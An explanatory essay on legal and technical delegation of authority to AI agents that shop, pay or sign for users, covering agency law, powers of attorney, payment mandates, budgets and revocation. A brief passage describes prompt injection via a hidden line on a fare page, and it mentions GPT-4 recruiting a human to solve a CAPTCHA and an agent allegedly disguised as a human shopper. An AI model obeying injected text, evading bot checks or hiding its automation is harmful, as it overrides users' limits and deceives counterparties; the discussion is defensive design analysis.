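# Delegated authority for AI agents that collect, buy or sign for their users

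## Acting for another person: the basic law and vocabulary

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as logging in, ordering or paying, toward a goal its user has set. People now use such software to deal with pharmacies, shops and government offices through procedures designed for humans. Before acting on a request, these organizations have to work out who is asking, for whom, and with what authority. For human go-betweens, the answers come mostly from agency law, the common-law rules about acting for another person. Lawyers disagree about how much of agency law applies to software.

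A user might ask an AI agent to arrange a prescription pickup, buy a return flight for at most $600, and file a benefits form. The company that supplies the agent's software is the provider. The pharmacy, airline and benefits office are the counterparties.

Each counterparty needs to know something different. The pharmacy must know which patient the request concerns and whether that patient wants this person to collect the medicine, since a mistake gives a stranger drugs and private health information. The airline cares less about who makes the booking. It needs the traveler's correct name, a payment that will go through, and some confidence that the customer will not later deny authorizing the purchase. It does not know about the $600 ceiling. The benefits office needs the claimant herself to confirm that the form is true, and it must know whether its rules let anyone else do so for her.

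### The three sides

Suppose first that the user sends her brother. He is then her representative, a human being with legal authority to act for her, and she is, in legal terms, the principal. The usual American reference is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of case law that courts often follow. Under its definition, agency requires consent from both sides. The user must show that she wants her brother to act on her behalf and under her control, and he must agree.

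Whether one person represents another in law depends on control as much as consent. Deborah DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* gives the example of a sponsor who put $8,000 into a website. The sponsor had no right to decide what the site's operator published, so the operator was not its representative, and the sponsor was not liable for an allegedly defamatory message the operator posted.

Much of agency law exists to protect the counterparty, the third party in the relation. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that if a user could keep her representative's good bargains and walk away from the bad ones, nobody would deal with representatives, and she would lose the help she sought. She therefore has to stand by some deals that she did not want.

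### When a representative's act binds the user

Actual authority is authority that the user gave. The representative has it if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what she said or did that she wants this done. An instruction to buy a return flight for at most $600 gives the brother actual authority to buy at $580 but not at $640.

No instruction covers every detail, so actual authority includes whatever the instruction reasonably implies. In an example from Desai and Riedl, a boss tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask questions. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant probably had the authority to do this, given the urgency and the lack of direction. The flight errand leaves similar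 details open, such as layovers, baggage and whether to pay extra for a refundable fare.

Actual authority also covers some mistakes, so a spending cap does not prevent bad decisions within it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the case of an Indian government department that lets an AI agent refund fees of up to 5,000 rupees. A refund within that limit is still authorized even if the agent grants it on a false premise. Similarly, if a brother buying seats for his sister pays $590 because he wrongly thinks the cheaper ones have gone, she is still bound by the purchase.

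Apparent authority exists when a counterparty reasonably believes, because of something the user said or did, that another person has authority to act for her. If she once told the airline's booking desk that her brother handles her travel, and never mentioned a cap, the airline can hold her to the $640 ticket. The brother's own assurances can't create apparent authority, however convincing they are.

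DeMott discusses two cases with opposite outcomes. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express*, a man ordered scrap railcars from an e-mail address at Recovery Express's domain, and his check for $115,757.36 bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express and lost. The court reasoned that giving someone an e-mail address shows some connection with the company but no power to buy railcars; otherwise the night watchman could sign the same contracts as the president. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.*, a record company told its representative to hire singers only on conditional pay. He promised them unconditional pay, which was normal in the trade, and the company had to honor it. The singers did not know about the limit and had no reason to suspect one.

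A related rule, estoppel, can make a user liable even if she never said anything to the counterparty. It may apply if she carelessly caused the counterparty to believe that the agent had authority, or knew of that belief and took no reasonable steps to correct it, and the counterparty was harmed by relying on it.

Ratification is approval after the act. If the brother buys the $640 ticket without authority and tells his sister, she ratifies the purchase by checking in for the flight. The purchase is then hers, as if she had allowed it from the start.

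A person cannot delegate an act that the law requires her to do herself. If the benefits office's rules require the claimant's personal declaration, her brother's signature does not count as hers, even if she told him to sign. For other important matters, she may need a power of attorney, a formal document that grants authority in advance.

### What the representative owes

A human representative owes the user several duties, and the most important here are loyalty, obedience and care. Loyalty means acting for her benefit in everything connected with the errand. The brother may not take a commission from the airline for steering her to a more expensive fare, or use what he learned at the pharmacy for his own benefit, unless she agrees after he has told her the material facts. Obedience means staying within his actual authority and following her lawful instructions. Care means working with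 the competence and diligence that people normally bring to similar work, and more if he has special skills. She also has duties to him, including repaying what he properly spends.

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that instructions are nearly always ambiguous, so a representative has to infer what the user wants and sometimes go back and ask. Because the representative must also be loyal, the user does not need to list every way he could exploit a gap in the instructions.

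### Tool or representative

An AI agent could not be a representative as the brother is, according to DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement. In her view only a person can be one, meaning someone or something that can hold rights and owe obligations. Intelligence has little to do with it. A program cannot be a representative however capable it is, even though a child with minimal ability can bind an adult to a contract that the child could not make alone.

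The rest of the scheme then fails to apply, because software cannot consent to the relationship, owe duties or be sued for disobeying. Desai and Riedl add that agency law keeps human representatives in line largely through the threat of liability, which cannot deter a program. An AI agent with no interests of its own might still be disloyal. Commercial companies build these agents, as Kolt observes, and one might use a user's confidential information for someone else's marketing.

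The remaining option is to treat the software as the user's tool. DeMott compares it to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If the program malfunctions, even in ways neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the user's position under agency law is the same as with any other faulty instrument. American statutes on electronic contracts rest on the same idea. But DeMott's comparison dates from 2006, well before software could plan an errand from a one-line request. The Restatement's comment on the point, which Kolt quotes, also describes programs as instruments of their users only "at present".

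On August 4, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit took a similar view in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a case about a shopping assistant in Comet, the AI company Perplexity's web browser. The court concluded that the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) reports that the court considered the assistant, however advanced, "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

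The ruling supports the tool view less strongly than the phrase suggests. The court was interpreting one statute at a preliminary stage, and the result depended on the fact that the user's own browser, rather than Perplexity's servers, exchanged data with Amazon. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI."

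The competing view is that agency rules should apply by analogy, because of what the software does. Kolt collects the scholarship on both sides. Matthew Scherer, for instance, argues that agency law already deals with helpers who have discretion and sometimes use it against orders, a description that fits an AI agent better than a simple tool. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes the related point that a model cannot consent to anything, yet an organization that configures it, gives it credentials and presents it to the public has done most of what a principal does. Kolt also suggests a sliding scale, with the case for agency rules growing stronger as the software becomes more autonomous. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes a middle position, in which AI agents are "legal actors" that carry duties without being legal persons.

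The choice matters when the software errs. Suppose the AI agent buys the $640 ticket despite the user's $600 limit. On the tool view, the user bought it herself and has only the relief the law gives anyone who orders by mistake. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that principals who want out of a deal usually argue either that no agency existed or that the representative exceeded his authority. The tool view rules out both arguments, so her limit is a matter between her and the provider. Likewise, a wrong income figure on the benefits form counts as one she entered herself.

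On the agency view, the limit matters from the start. The software had no actual authority to spend $640, so the airline has to show apparent authority or show that she ratified the purchase. The railcar and singer cases support different answers on apparent authority. A saved password and card might show only a connection, like the e-mail address, or they might let an airline fairly assume that the software has the power to buy ordinary tickets. The second reading seems more natural for a $640 fare, but much less so for a $6,400 one. For everyday purchases, then, the two views will often lead to the same result.

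The two cases differ when the airline fails to show that the brother or the software had authority. The airline could seek to recover its loss from the brother himself. Software has no money, so somebody else has to bear the loss, and the liability rules determine who. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, thinks this makes agency law unhelpful where help is most needed. In his view, it releases the user when the software gets out of control, and wrongly presumes that the software itself is responsible.

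Perhaps for that reason, recent writers tend to use agency law's questions without adopting its conclusions. Kolt analyzes AI agents through the doctrine but takes no position on whether it applies to them directly. Desai and Riedl treat it as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. They argue that software cannot complete a purchase without the seller's cooperation, so limits in the seller's systems can constrain an AI agent more firmly than duties constrain a person. That seems too optimistic for an AI agent that uses the ordinary web page as the user would, as Comet's assistant did on Amazon's site after Amazon had refused permission.

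### Identity, authentication and authorization

Whichever view prevails, the pharmacy has to decide today whether to release the medicine, and that depends on several checks that people often confuse. Identity proofing usually happens once. When the user opened her pharmacy account, the pharmacy looked at her driver's license and linked the account to the right patient record. Authentication happens every time someone logs in. A password and a code from her phone show that the person or program logging in holds the credentials for that account. Authorization is the decision about what that person or program may do, such as seeing the list of medicines, requesting a refill, or naming someone else to collect the medicine.

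Passing one check does not settle the next. If the AI agent logs in with the patient's password, authentication succeeds, but the pharmacy learns only that someone has her password. If the agent has its own credential, the pharmacy may know exactly which provider's program is calling, but not whether the patient sent it, or whether she meant to let it read her whole medication history when it only had to arrange one pickup. The same problem already existed at the pharmacy counter, where the brother's driver's license proves who he is but not that his sister wants him to have her pills. An error in identity proofing also undermines the later checks, because a successful login then opens the wrong patient's record.

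### Delegation and impersonation

An AI agent that uses the patient's own password is impersonating her, in the technical sense that the pharmacy sees only the patient. Under delegation, the pharmacy sees the agent and knows whom it acts for. Impersonation need not involve fraud, since the patient may have shared her password willingly. But the pharmacy cannot give the agent narrower permissions than the patient has if it cannot tell the two apart, and its records will show the patient doing everything herself.

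Desai and Riedl explain that, under agency law, a human representative who does not disclose that he is acting for somebody else becomes a party to the contract and may have to perform it himself. This gives him a reason to disclose that an AI agent lacks, and the agent's provider may have a reason to keep quiet. Before Perplexity released its Comet assistant, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to send a distinctive user-agent string, the text that identifies a visiting program to a website, which would have let Amazon detect and block the assistant. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised the software as a human shopper. Perplexity replied, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undercut its advertising. A district judge sided with Amazon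 in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit then vacated her order but left Amazon free to restrict access through its terms of service.

So when an AI agent identifies itself, the shop can use that information to refuse it, for good reasons or self-interested ones. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes an arrangement that would give AI agents less reason to hide that they are automated. A user could authorize an AI agent to use her account as her representative, within the permissions she already has, and could withdraw that authority at any time. The shop could not refuse the agent merely for being automated if it also met verifiable standards, including explicit authorization, data minimization and a record that others can audit. The shop could still exclude any agent that failed to meet them. The paper's argument is based on an economic model with illustrative simulations. For now,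 a shop's power to refuse AI agents depends mostly on its own terms and technical barriers.

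## Choosing the legal form of the authority

Before delegating a task, a user needs to know whether the law lets someone else do it for her. If it does, a spoken or typed instruction is often enough. Some counterparties require their own form, and authority that is broad, or that must continue if she becomes too ill to make decisions, usually requires a power of attorney. An AI agent is much better suited to acting on informal instructions than under a power of attorney.

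### Acts that only the user can do

Voting is the clearest example of a decision that nobody can make for someone else. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which governs decisions for people in England and Wales who lack the mental capacity to make them, lets nobody decide how such a person votes in a public election or referendum. Nor can anyone consent under the Act to marriage, sexual relations or an adoption order on the person's behalf. If a birth parent cannot consent to an adoption, neither a representative nor a court can do so in the parent's place. The adoption rules on dispensing with consent apply instead, according to *Excluded decisions*, the official notes on these sections. A British voter who has made up her own mind can, however, appoint a proxy to cast her ballot.

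Florida's power of attorney statute bars a representative from making or revoking a will for the person who appointed him, or voting for that person in a public election. The Uniform Probate Code, a model statute on inheritance, does let someone else sign the maker's name on a will, but only at the maker's direction and generally where the maker can see or hear it happen. The official comments to the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) describe this rule. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL), a body of state-appointed lawyers who draft model legislation, wrote the act, and most American states have now adopted something like it.

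An AI agent may draft the will or summarize the candidates' positions. The user still has to sign or vote herself.

### When an instruction or a form is enough

Most everyday errands, including the brother's flight purchase, need no document.

Even an informal note may count as a power of attorney. NCCUSL defines one as any "writing or other record" that lets a representative act in the user's place, whether or not it uses the term. The user may sign with an electronic sound, symbol or process. An e-mail from her to her brother could therefore qualify if it reads like a grant of authority. It would be weak, though, because the rules that press banks to accept a power of attorney apply only when a notary or similar official appears to have verified the signature.

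Government agencies often have their own forms for tax and benefits matters, and separate law covers health-care decisions. The uniform act does not govern these forms or health-care decisions. But its drafters tried to reduce the need for special government forms by letting a representative with general authority over a subject file documents and talk to officials about it.

Banks also have their own power of attorney forms. Nolo's *Can Banks Refuse a Power of Attorney?*, a guide from a legal publisher, warns that completing one for every institution can quickly become overwhelming. A bank's form makes sense for someone with one or two accounts, and a general power of attorney makes sense for someone whose affairs are spread across more institutions.

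The counterparty's own form or permission screen is the more promising way to authorize an AI agent. A bank and its customer can agree that a program may use specified parts of the customer's account, whether or not the program is a legal person.

### How the uniform act works

Under NCCUSL's act, only an individual can grant a power of attorney, but the representative can be any "person", a term that includes corporations, partnerships and government bodies. The user signs the document or directs another individual to sign her name in her presence. The document is valid without a notary, but if she acknowledges her signature before one, the law presumes that it is genuine. A photocopy or electronic copy usually has the same effect as the original. The authority begins when she signs unless she chooses a later date or event.

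If the document grants general authority over "banks and other financial institutions", that phrase alone gives the representative a long list of statutory powers. He may open and close accounts, withdraw money by check or electronic transfer, receive statements, enter a safe deposit box, and apply for and use credit and debit cards. He may also borrow money and pledge the user's personal property as security. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023), in force since July 1, 2024, contains almost the same list. A user who only wants her electricity bill paid should shorten the list, as the act allows.

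The document must grant some powers expressly rather than in general words, because misusing them could drain the user's property or undo her plans for inheritance. These include making gifts, creating or changing a trust, changing who receives an account or insurance payout at her death, and delegating the authority to somebody else. Even a representative with express power to make gifts cannot normally give her property to himself unless he is her spouse, ancestor or descendant.

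A representative can accept the appointment simply by starting to act. Whatever the document says, he must then act in good faith, stay within the authority the user granted, and follow her reasonable expectations as far as he knows them, and otherwise her best interest. Unless the document changes them, his other duties include loyalty, ordinary care and keeping records of transactions. If the user asks for an account of what he has done, he has 30 days to provide it, or to explain in writing why he needs up to 30 more. If he breaks the rules and her property loses value, he must make up the loss.

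NCCUSL's act relaxes the traditional common-law rule that a representative must act solely for the user's benefit. The representative may also benefit himself if he acts carefully and in the user's best interest. NCCUSL made this change because most representatives are relatives who share property with the user or expect to inherit from her.

A power of attorney ends when the user dies or revokes it, or when its purpose is complete. It also ends if the representative dies, resigns or loses capacity and the document names no replacement. If the representative is the user's spouse, the authority normally ends when either of them files for divorce. A power of attorney does not expire just because it is old, and a newer one cancels it only if it expressly says so. The user is still bound if the representative or a bank acts in good faith without actual knowledge that the power has ended, for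 example because the user tore up the document but nobody told the bank.

These are model rules, and state laws vary. According to a Michigan Legislature (2023) bill analysis, 30 other states had a similar process. Florida requires two witnesses and a notary. According to Justia's *Power of Attorney Laws*, a 50-state survey, a power of attorney in Arizona survives the user's incapacity only if it contains wording to that effect.

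### When a counterparty must accept the document

Banks have often been reluctant to honor powers of attorney. In a national survey cited by NCCUSL, 63 percent of probate and elder-law practitioners reported occasional difficulty getting one accepted, and 17 percent reported frequent difficulty.

A counterparty that accepts a notarized power of attorney in good faith, without actual knowledge of a problem, may rely on it even if someone forged the signature or the representative is exceeding his authority. The user bears that risk. In return, the counterparty may refuse the power only for a recognized reason.

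The recipient has seven business days after receiving the document to accept it or request an English translation or the representative's certification of the facts under penalty of perjury. It may also request a lawyer's opinion on a legal point if it gives its reason in writing. After receiving what it requested, it has five business days to accept the document. It may not demand a different form for authority that the document already grants.

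A counterparty may still refuse if it believes in good faith that the power is invalid or does not cover the request, or if it knows that the power has ended. It may also refuse if it suspects the representative of abusing the user and reports the suspicion to adult protective services. A shop or other counterparty that is free to turn the user away may also turn away her representative, so the duty to accept will help mostly with banks and others that already owe her a service.

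The penalties for wrongly refusing a power of attorney are mild. A court can order the counterparty to accept the document and to pay reasonable attorney's fees and costs. States can also choose a narrower version of the rule, which covers only powers of attorney on the statute's standard form or certain military ones. These rules are little help to a user who has a bill due within days. Nolo reports that banks may put a valid document through several rounds of internal review, or object that it is old or not on the bank's form. Neither objection is valid under the uniform act where the full duty to accept applies. Nolo advises filing the document with each bank before anyone needs it, and perhaps having the representative try a small transaction.

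### Registration in England and Wales

In England and Wales, much of the checking happens before the authority can be used. A user who wants her representative's authority to continue if she loses mental capacity makes a lasting power of attorney. One kind covers property and finances, and another covers health and welfare. An independent person, the certificate provider, must confirm that she understands the document and that nobody is pressuring her. The Office of the Public Guardian, a government agency, must also register the document before anyone can use it.

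After registration, the user or her representative can create an access code online and give it to a bank. The bank enters the code and the user's surname on a government website to see whether the power is valid and who may act under it. The code expires after 30 days.

An American bank usually has to judge from the document and the representative's own certification whether the power is still in force, while the English bank can check an official record. Registration takes weeks, however, whereas a power of attorney under the American act can take effect on the day the user signs it. The code shows the bank that the brother is his sister's representative, but not that the person presenting the code is her brother.

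### Whether a user can appoint an AI agent

A user cannot appoint an AI agent under a power of attorney in England or under the American act. In England, a lasting power of attorney can go only to an adult individual or, for property and finances, a trust corporation. The American act requires the agent to be a "person", and software is not on its list of persons. A program has no legal existence apart from the people and companies that own and run it, though the list's last item, "any other legal or commercial entity", is loose enough to invite argument.

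State wording can be even narrower. The definition of "person" in the Utah Legislature's *H.B. 181* ends with "other legal entity", without the word "commercial". The Florida Legislature's *Qualifications of agent; execution of power of attorney* allows only an adult human being or a financial institution with authority to conduct trust business in the state to act as the representative.

The objection that software cannot consent, which *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) also raises, is somewhat weaker for a power of attorney, because a representative can accept by conduct. A program that starts paying bills has outwardly done the same thing as a brother who accepts the role by paying them. The definition of "person" in NCCUSL's act supports a stronger objection to naming a program as representative. The rest of the act is consistent with that definition, because it covers resigning, certifying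 facts under penalty of perjury and repaying a loss, none of which a program can do.

The uniform act counts a corporation as a person, so in a state that follows the model definition, a user could appoint the company that supplies her AI agent. The company would then owe her a representative's duties, and if she chose it for the expertise it advertised, a court would consider that expertise in judging its care. A cautious company might refuse the appointment or ask for a clause excusing it from liability. The act permits such clauses, but they cannot excuse dishonesty, an improper motive or reckless indifference to her interests.

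Powell (2020), in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, raises the possibility of an "algorithmic entity", roughly a company that software controls. Even then, the company would be the user's representative, not the software. A user who writes her AI agent's name on the authorization form has recorded what she wanted, but she has no document that a bank must accept.

### Whether a representative can use one

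Suppose the user appoints her brother instead, and he wants an AI agent to do some of the work. The common law normally forbids a representative to appoint a subagent, meaning another person who performs the representative's task for the same user. Kolt gives two exceptions. The brother may appoint a subagent if he reasonably believes, from something the user said or did, that she consents. He may also appoint one in an emergency or other unforeseen situation, when he cannot reach her and has to protect her interests.

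NCCUSL's act is stricter about delegation. Someone who holds a power of attorney may delegate that authority only if the document expressly permits it. By default, he may still hire an accountant, a lawyer, an investment manager or another adviser, and he is not liable for the adviser's mistakes if he chooses and monitors the adviser carefully.

How far these rules restrict software probably depends on who makes the decisions. If the AI agent downloads the sister's statements, lists the bills due and prepares payments for her brother to approve, he is using a tool, and nothing in the act forbids that. If he tells it to run her finances and looks in once a month, he has handed over the judgment she chose him for. A court might treat that as delegation without permission, or it might hold that software cannot receive authority at all and ask whether he took proper care of her money, and he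 could lose in either case.

He also lacks a protection he would have with human help. The act excuses him for the mistakes of a "person" he selected and monitored carefully, and software is not a person. He may therefore escape liability if his accountant pays the wrong bill, but if an AI agent makes the same mistake, he has to show that his own conduct was careful enough. A sensible power of attorney would name the tasks for which he may use an AI agent and those he must decide himself. That clause would be good evidence of what his sister expected, although it would not make the program a representative.

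AI agents also delegate work. Kolt notes that AutoGPT, an early example, could create other agents to help it. In a test of OpenAI's GPT-4 model, researchers used it to recruit a human crowd worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle for telling people from bots. Kolt thinks the common-law rule on subagents could perhaps be adapted to such cases. An AI agent would then need some sign of the user's consent before bringing in another program or person, except in an emergency. That seems right as a default for errands, because a user who trusts one program with her bank login has not agreed to share it with others.

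### If the user loses capacity

At common law, a user's incapacity ended her representative's authority, as an article from the American Bar Association (ABA) explains. She therefore lost her helper when she most needed one. A durable power of attorney continues after she loses capacity. Under NCCUSL's act, every power of attorney is durable unless it expressly provides otherwise. The act treats her as incapacitated if an impairment leaves her unable to manage her property or business affairs, or if she is missing, detained or unable to return to the United States. If a court later appoints a guardian for her property, the representative's authority continues unless the court limits or ends it.

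Some users prefer a "springing" power, which begins only when they lose capacity. Somebody, often a doctor, then has to certify the incapacity, and Nolo advises against springing powers because of the practical difficulties. The act's drafters preferred immediate powers because they believed that anyone the user would trust to act for her later should be trustworthy enough to hold the power now.

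An ordinary instruction to an AI agent lacks this protection. Suppose a user tells the program in January to pay her bills every month, and in March a stroke leaves her unable to manage her money. The program will probably keep paying, because its instructions haven't changed. If agency rules apply to it by analogy, its authority ended in March under the common-law rule. If it is only her tool, the payments count as her own acts, even though she can no longer check or stop them. The bank's position is also uncertain. The uniform act protects a bank that honors a nondurable power of attorney without knowing of the incapacity, but an instruction to software is not a power of attorney.

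A durable power of attorney for someone she trusts, such as her brother, closes most of this gap. He could review what the program is doing, then stop it or keep it running under his own supervision. She has to sign the power of attorney while she still understands it, so she should do it when she first gives the program a standing instruction.

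## Writing the authority down: scope, limits, expiry and revocation

If a user asks her brother to "book me a flight home for under $600", he can rely on knowing where she lives and how she likes to travel. An AI agent can act on the same sentence, but nobody can check the purchase against it without guessing what she meant. A mandate is a fuller record of what she allowed, including the limits, the conditions and when the permission ends.

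### The fields of a mandate

Suppose the user is in Lisbon and lives in Denver. Her mandate might contain these entries:

| Field | Entry for the flight home |
|---|---|
| Permitted action | Buy one economy ticket from Lisbon to Denver in her name, with no paid extras except one checked bag |
| Counterparties | Three named airlines |
| Price per purchase | At most $599.99, including taxes and the bag |
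| Total budget | $599.99 across all attempts |
| Time window | Depart on December 18 or 19 |
| Data the agent may disclose | Name, date of birth, passport number, e-mail address and one payment card |
| Fresh approval | Any nonrefundable fare, and any change after purchase |
| Expiry | Friday at 6 p.m., or as soon as the agent has bought a ticket |
| Passing work on | Other programs may search but not buy |
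| When the instruction is silent | Allow three hours for any connection with customs; otherwise stop and ask |

Several of these fields already exist in technical specifications. The *Payment Mandate* in AP2, a published protocol for purchases by AI agents, covers payees, price, total budget, payment dates and expiry. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the identity company ChainIT, also lists the purpose, the thresholds for extra approval, the conditions for revocation and a rule on passing authority to others.

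Software applies such entries literally. In AP2 the price limit is a whole number of cents, so "under $600" becomes 59999, and entering 600 by mistake would cap the fare at six dollars. One of the specification's examples breaks this rule with a maximum of 100.50, and the specification doesn't give a unit for the separate budget field.

The price limit and the total budget are the same here because the user wants one ticket. If she flew home every month, she might allow $600 per ticket and $5,000 for the year. AP2's date field controls only when the payment may happen, so a ticket bought today for the wrong month would still satisfy it. The travel dates belong in the description of what the agent may buy, which AP2 handles separately in its *Checkout Mandate*.

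The data entry limits what the agent may tell the airline about her. The mandate also contains private information, such as the most she will pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the agent to show each party only the parts of the mandate that party needs for its own check. The price limit is in the part that payment companies check, so the airline need not learn that she would have paid $599.

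AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish the task, and its sample mandate lasts 3,600 seconds. An hour is enough for a quick search but not for an agent waiting for fares to drop. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that authority can go stale before it expires, for example because the task is complete or the user has changed her instructions. This mandate therefore also ends with the first purchase. If the user books a seat herself by phone, she still has to cancel the mandate, or the agent may buy a second seat.

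### A ticket that meets every stated term

*Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a client alert from the law firm Goodwin, describes a ticket that fits all of the user's specifications but leaves her only one hour between flights to clear customs and recheck her bags. On the Denver errand, the equivalent might be a refundable $540 ticket from a named airline, on the right date, with a connection in Newark. It would pass every check on price, airline, date and approval.

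The user could argue that she never authorized the purchase, because any traveler would assume that the ticket must be usable. Her brother would probably have understood that. A program that compares a purchase with a list of fields applies that condition only if somebody writes it down, and the last row of the table would have ruled out this ticket.

That row works because it states a number. Simply telling the agent to ask when in doubt is weaker, because an agent that has not noticed the problem will not ask. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limits, such as one on connection times, but each needs its own data format and an exact rule for checking it. The airline's software would also have to support the new limit, so at first the provider may have to run the check itself before the agent pays.

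Nobody can foresee every gap. Goodwin notes that making the user review the terms before each purchase would reduce the risk but make the product less attractive. A sensible compromise is for the provider to supply defaults for common errands, such as minimum connection times for travel, and let the user change them.

### Steps that need fresh approval

The agent could fill the remaining gaps by asking the user about everything. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how people without software backgrounds handle such requests. The 113 participants supervised a simulated AI agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

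The group with standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. When out-of-scope actions came back to these participants, they approved 133 of 199. They agreed to a $25 airport lounge pass 19 times out of 31, compared with 11 out of 34 in the group that decided on every action. Overall, the group with standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach. The reason is unclear, and the size of the gap calls for caution because some of the group's members joined after random assignment had ended.

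The result still supports settling a question in the mandate whenever the user already knows the answer. With "no paid extras" in the mandate, the agent can decline the lounge pass without asking. Fresh approval is better suited to choices that depend on what the agent finds, such as whether a nonrefundable fare is cheap enough to justify the risk.

### Turning the sentence into fixed rules

Few people will fill in ten fields to buy a plane ticket. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI model fill in most of them. The user writes what she wants in ordinary language, and the model translates it into rules that conventional software can enforce. She then reviews, corrects and confirms the rules. For the flight, the model might fill in Denver for "home" from her profile and leave the dates for her to supply.

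The alternative is to let the model reinterpret her sentence at every step. Its interpretation may then vary from one web page to the next, and an attacker can try to change it through prompt injection, which means placing text where the agent will read it and follow it instead of the user's instructions. A fare-comparison page might contain a hidden line saying that the traveler has approved business class. If separate software enforces the limit as a fixed number, the line may still fool the agent but cannot raise the limit. Fixed rules also leave a record that others can inspect after a dispute.

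South and colleagues think rules work best for limiting resources, such as which accounts, files or websites the agent may use. An open-ended task such as "find me a sensible itinerary" is harder to write as a rule than a limit such as "use only this card".

Models can also make mistakes when translating a sentence into a rule. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, found that models often drop qualifiers such as "for their team", which makes the rule broader than the original sentence. Models also omit prohibitions or turn permission for one nurse into permission for all nurses. Similarly, "under $600 if it's refundable" could become a $600 limit with no refund condition.

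When Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy had a model turn 372 access rules into code with a single prompt, only 15.3 percent of the results were correct. A staged process raised this to 50.3 percent by extracting the parts of each rule, checking them against a fixed vocabulary and testing the resulting code. The standard was strict, since code could fail for poor style as well as for wrong meaning.

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) reports much better results on a different measure, whether the rules matched the meaning of the sentence. The model only filled in a fixed template, and a conventional program built the rules from it. The rules matched the meaning of 95.7 percent of 714 sentences. A further check translated each rule back into English and used a model to judge whether the original sentence stated it. This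 check flagged 10.5 percent of the sentences for human review and caught 26 of the 31 errors. Both studies used organizations' access rules, which are usually more carefully worded than a request typed on a phone.

Writing the rules back in plain language would also help the user. If a confirmation screen offers "one ticket, up to $599.99, refundable or not", she can see that her requirement for a refundable ticket is missing. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) adds the useful precaution of hiding the user's original sentence from the model that writes the rule back, so that the model cannot simply repeat it. AP2 requires the screen to run on conventional code without an AI model.

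Even a correct, confirmed rule can lose its limits later. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a user lets an AI agent send one summary to Alice, but the system then issues the agent a credential that says only "send mail". The mail service correctly accepts the credential, and would also deliver the summary to Bob. Habib and colleagues met a similar problem when they exported their rules to a government-built enforcement program whose language cannot express conditions. The conditions were kept only as comments, which the program ignores. A stricter version of the export left out every permission that had a condition, so the program refused those requests.

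### Reserving the budget before payment

A correct limit can still fail if two copies of the agent use it at once. Suppose the budget and the fare are both $600, and the user starts the errand on her phone, forgets, and starts it again on her laptop.

1. Copy A reads the spending record and finds $0 spent and $600 left.
2. Copy B reads the record before A has paid and finds the same.
3. Each copy confirms that $600 is within the $600 available, and each buys a ticket.
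4. The record now shows $1,200 spent.

Both copies checked the balance correctly, but checking it doesn't reserve any money. Checking the balance and reserving the money in one indivisible step fixes this. A's request then reduces the available balance from $600 to $0 before any payment begins, so B's request fails. If A's ticket costs $560, the remaining $40 returns to the budget.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested this kind of race with the fees AI agents run up by calling AI models. Agents that shared a budget without coordination overspent in all 30 trials, while each of three properly coordinated designs did not overspend in any trial.

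Another solution, which *Global Coherence* (2026) explains, is to divide the budget in advance, but then one agent cannot use another's unspent share. With $300 each, neither copy could buy the ticket, so this errand needs a single ledger. An airline cannot keep it, because each airline sees only its own sale. The card issuer or the provider is better placed. AP2 requires a running total for repeated purchases but adds each amount after approval, so whoever keeps the total must still make sure that one purchase is added before the next is checked.

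Timeouts create the same danger with only one agent. If the airline's payment page freezes, the purchase may or may not have gone through, and trying again may buy a second ticket. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) recommends keeping the budget reservation in place until the outcome is known. A repeated request can also carry the same identification number as the first, so that the airline recognizes the duplicate. Zhou and Zhang warn that this may not work with AI agents, which may react to a timeout by changing the order or switching to another seller, but keeping the reservation in place still blocks the second purchase.

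### What the user can lose after revocation

Revocation withdraws authority so that counterparties refuse later actions, but it may not take effect at once. An AI agent often works with an access token, a short-lived digital pass to stated parts of an account. If the airline checks only the expiry time on the token, it will keep accepting the token until then. The most the user can lose is roughly:

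**orders already accepted + (spending rate × time until the token stops working)**

Suppose a user's mandate has a price limit but no total budget, and the agent malfunctions and buys a $600 ticket every ten minutes. If she revokes the mandate just after the agent receives a one-hour token, it can still buy six more tickets, for a total of $3,600. A ten-minute token would reduce that to one ticket, or $600, if the issuer refuses to renew it. An enforced total budget of $600 would cap the loss at $600 with either token, which makes it the better protection for a single purchase.

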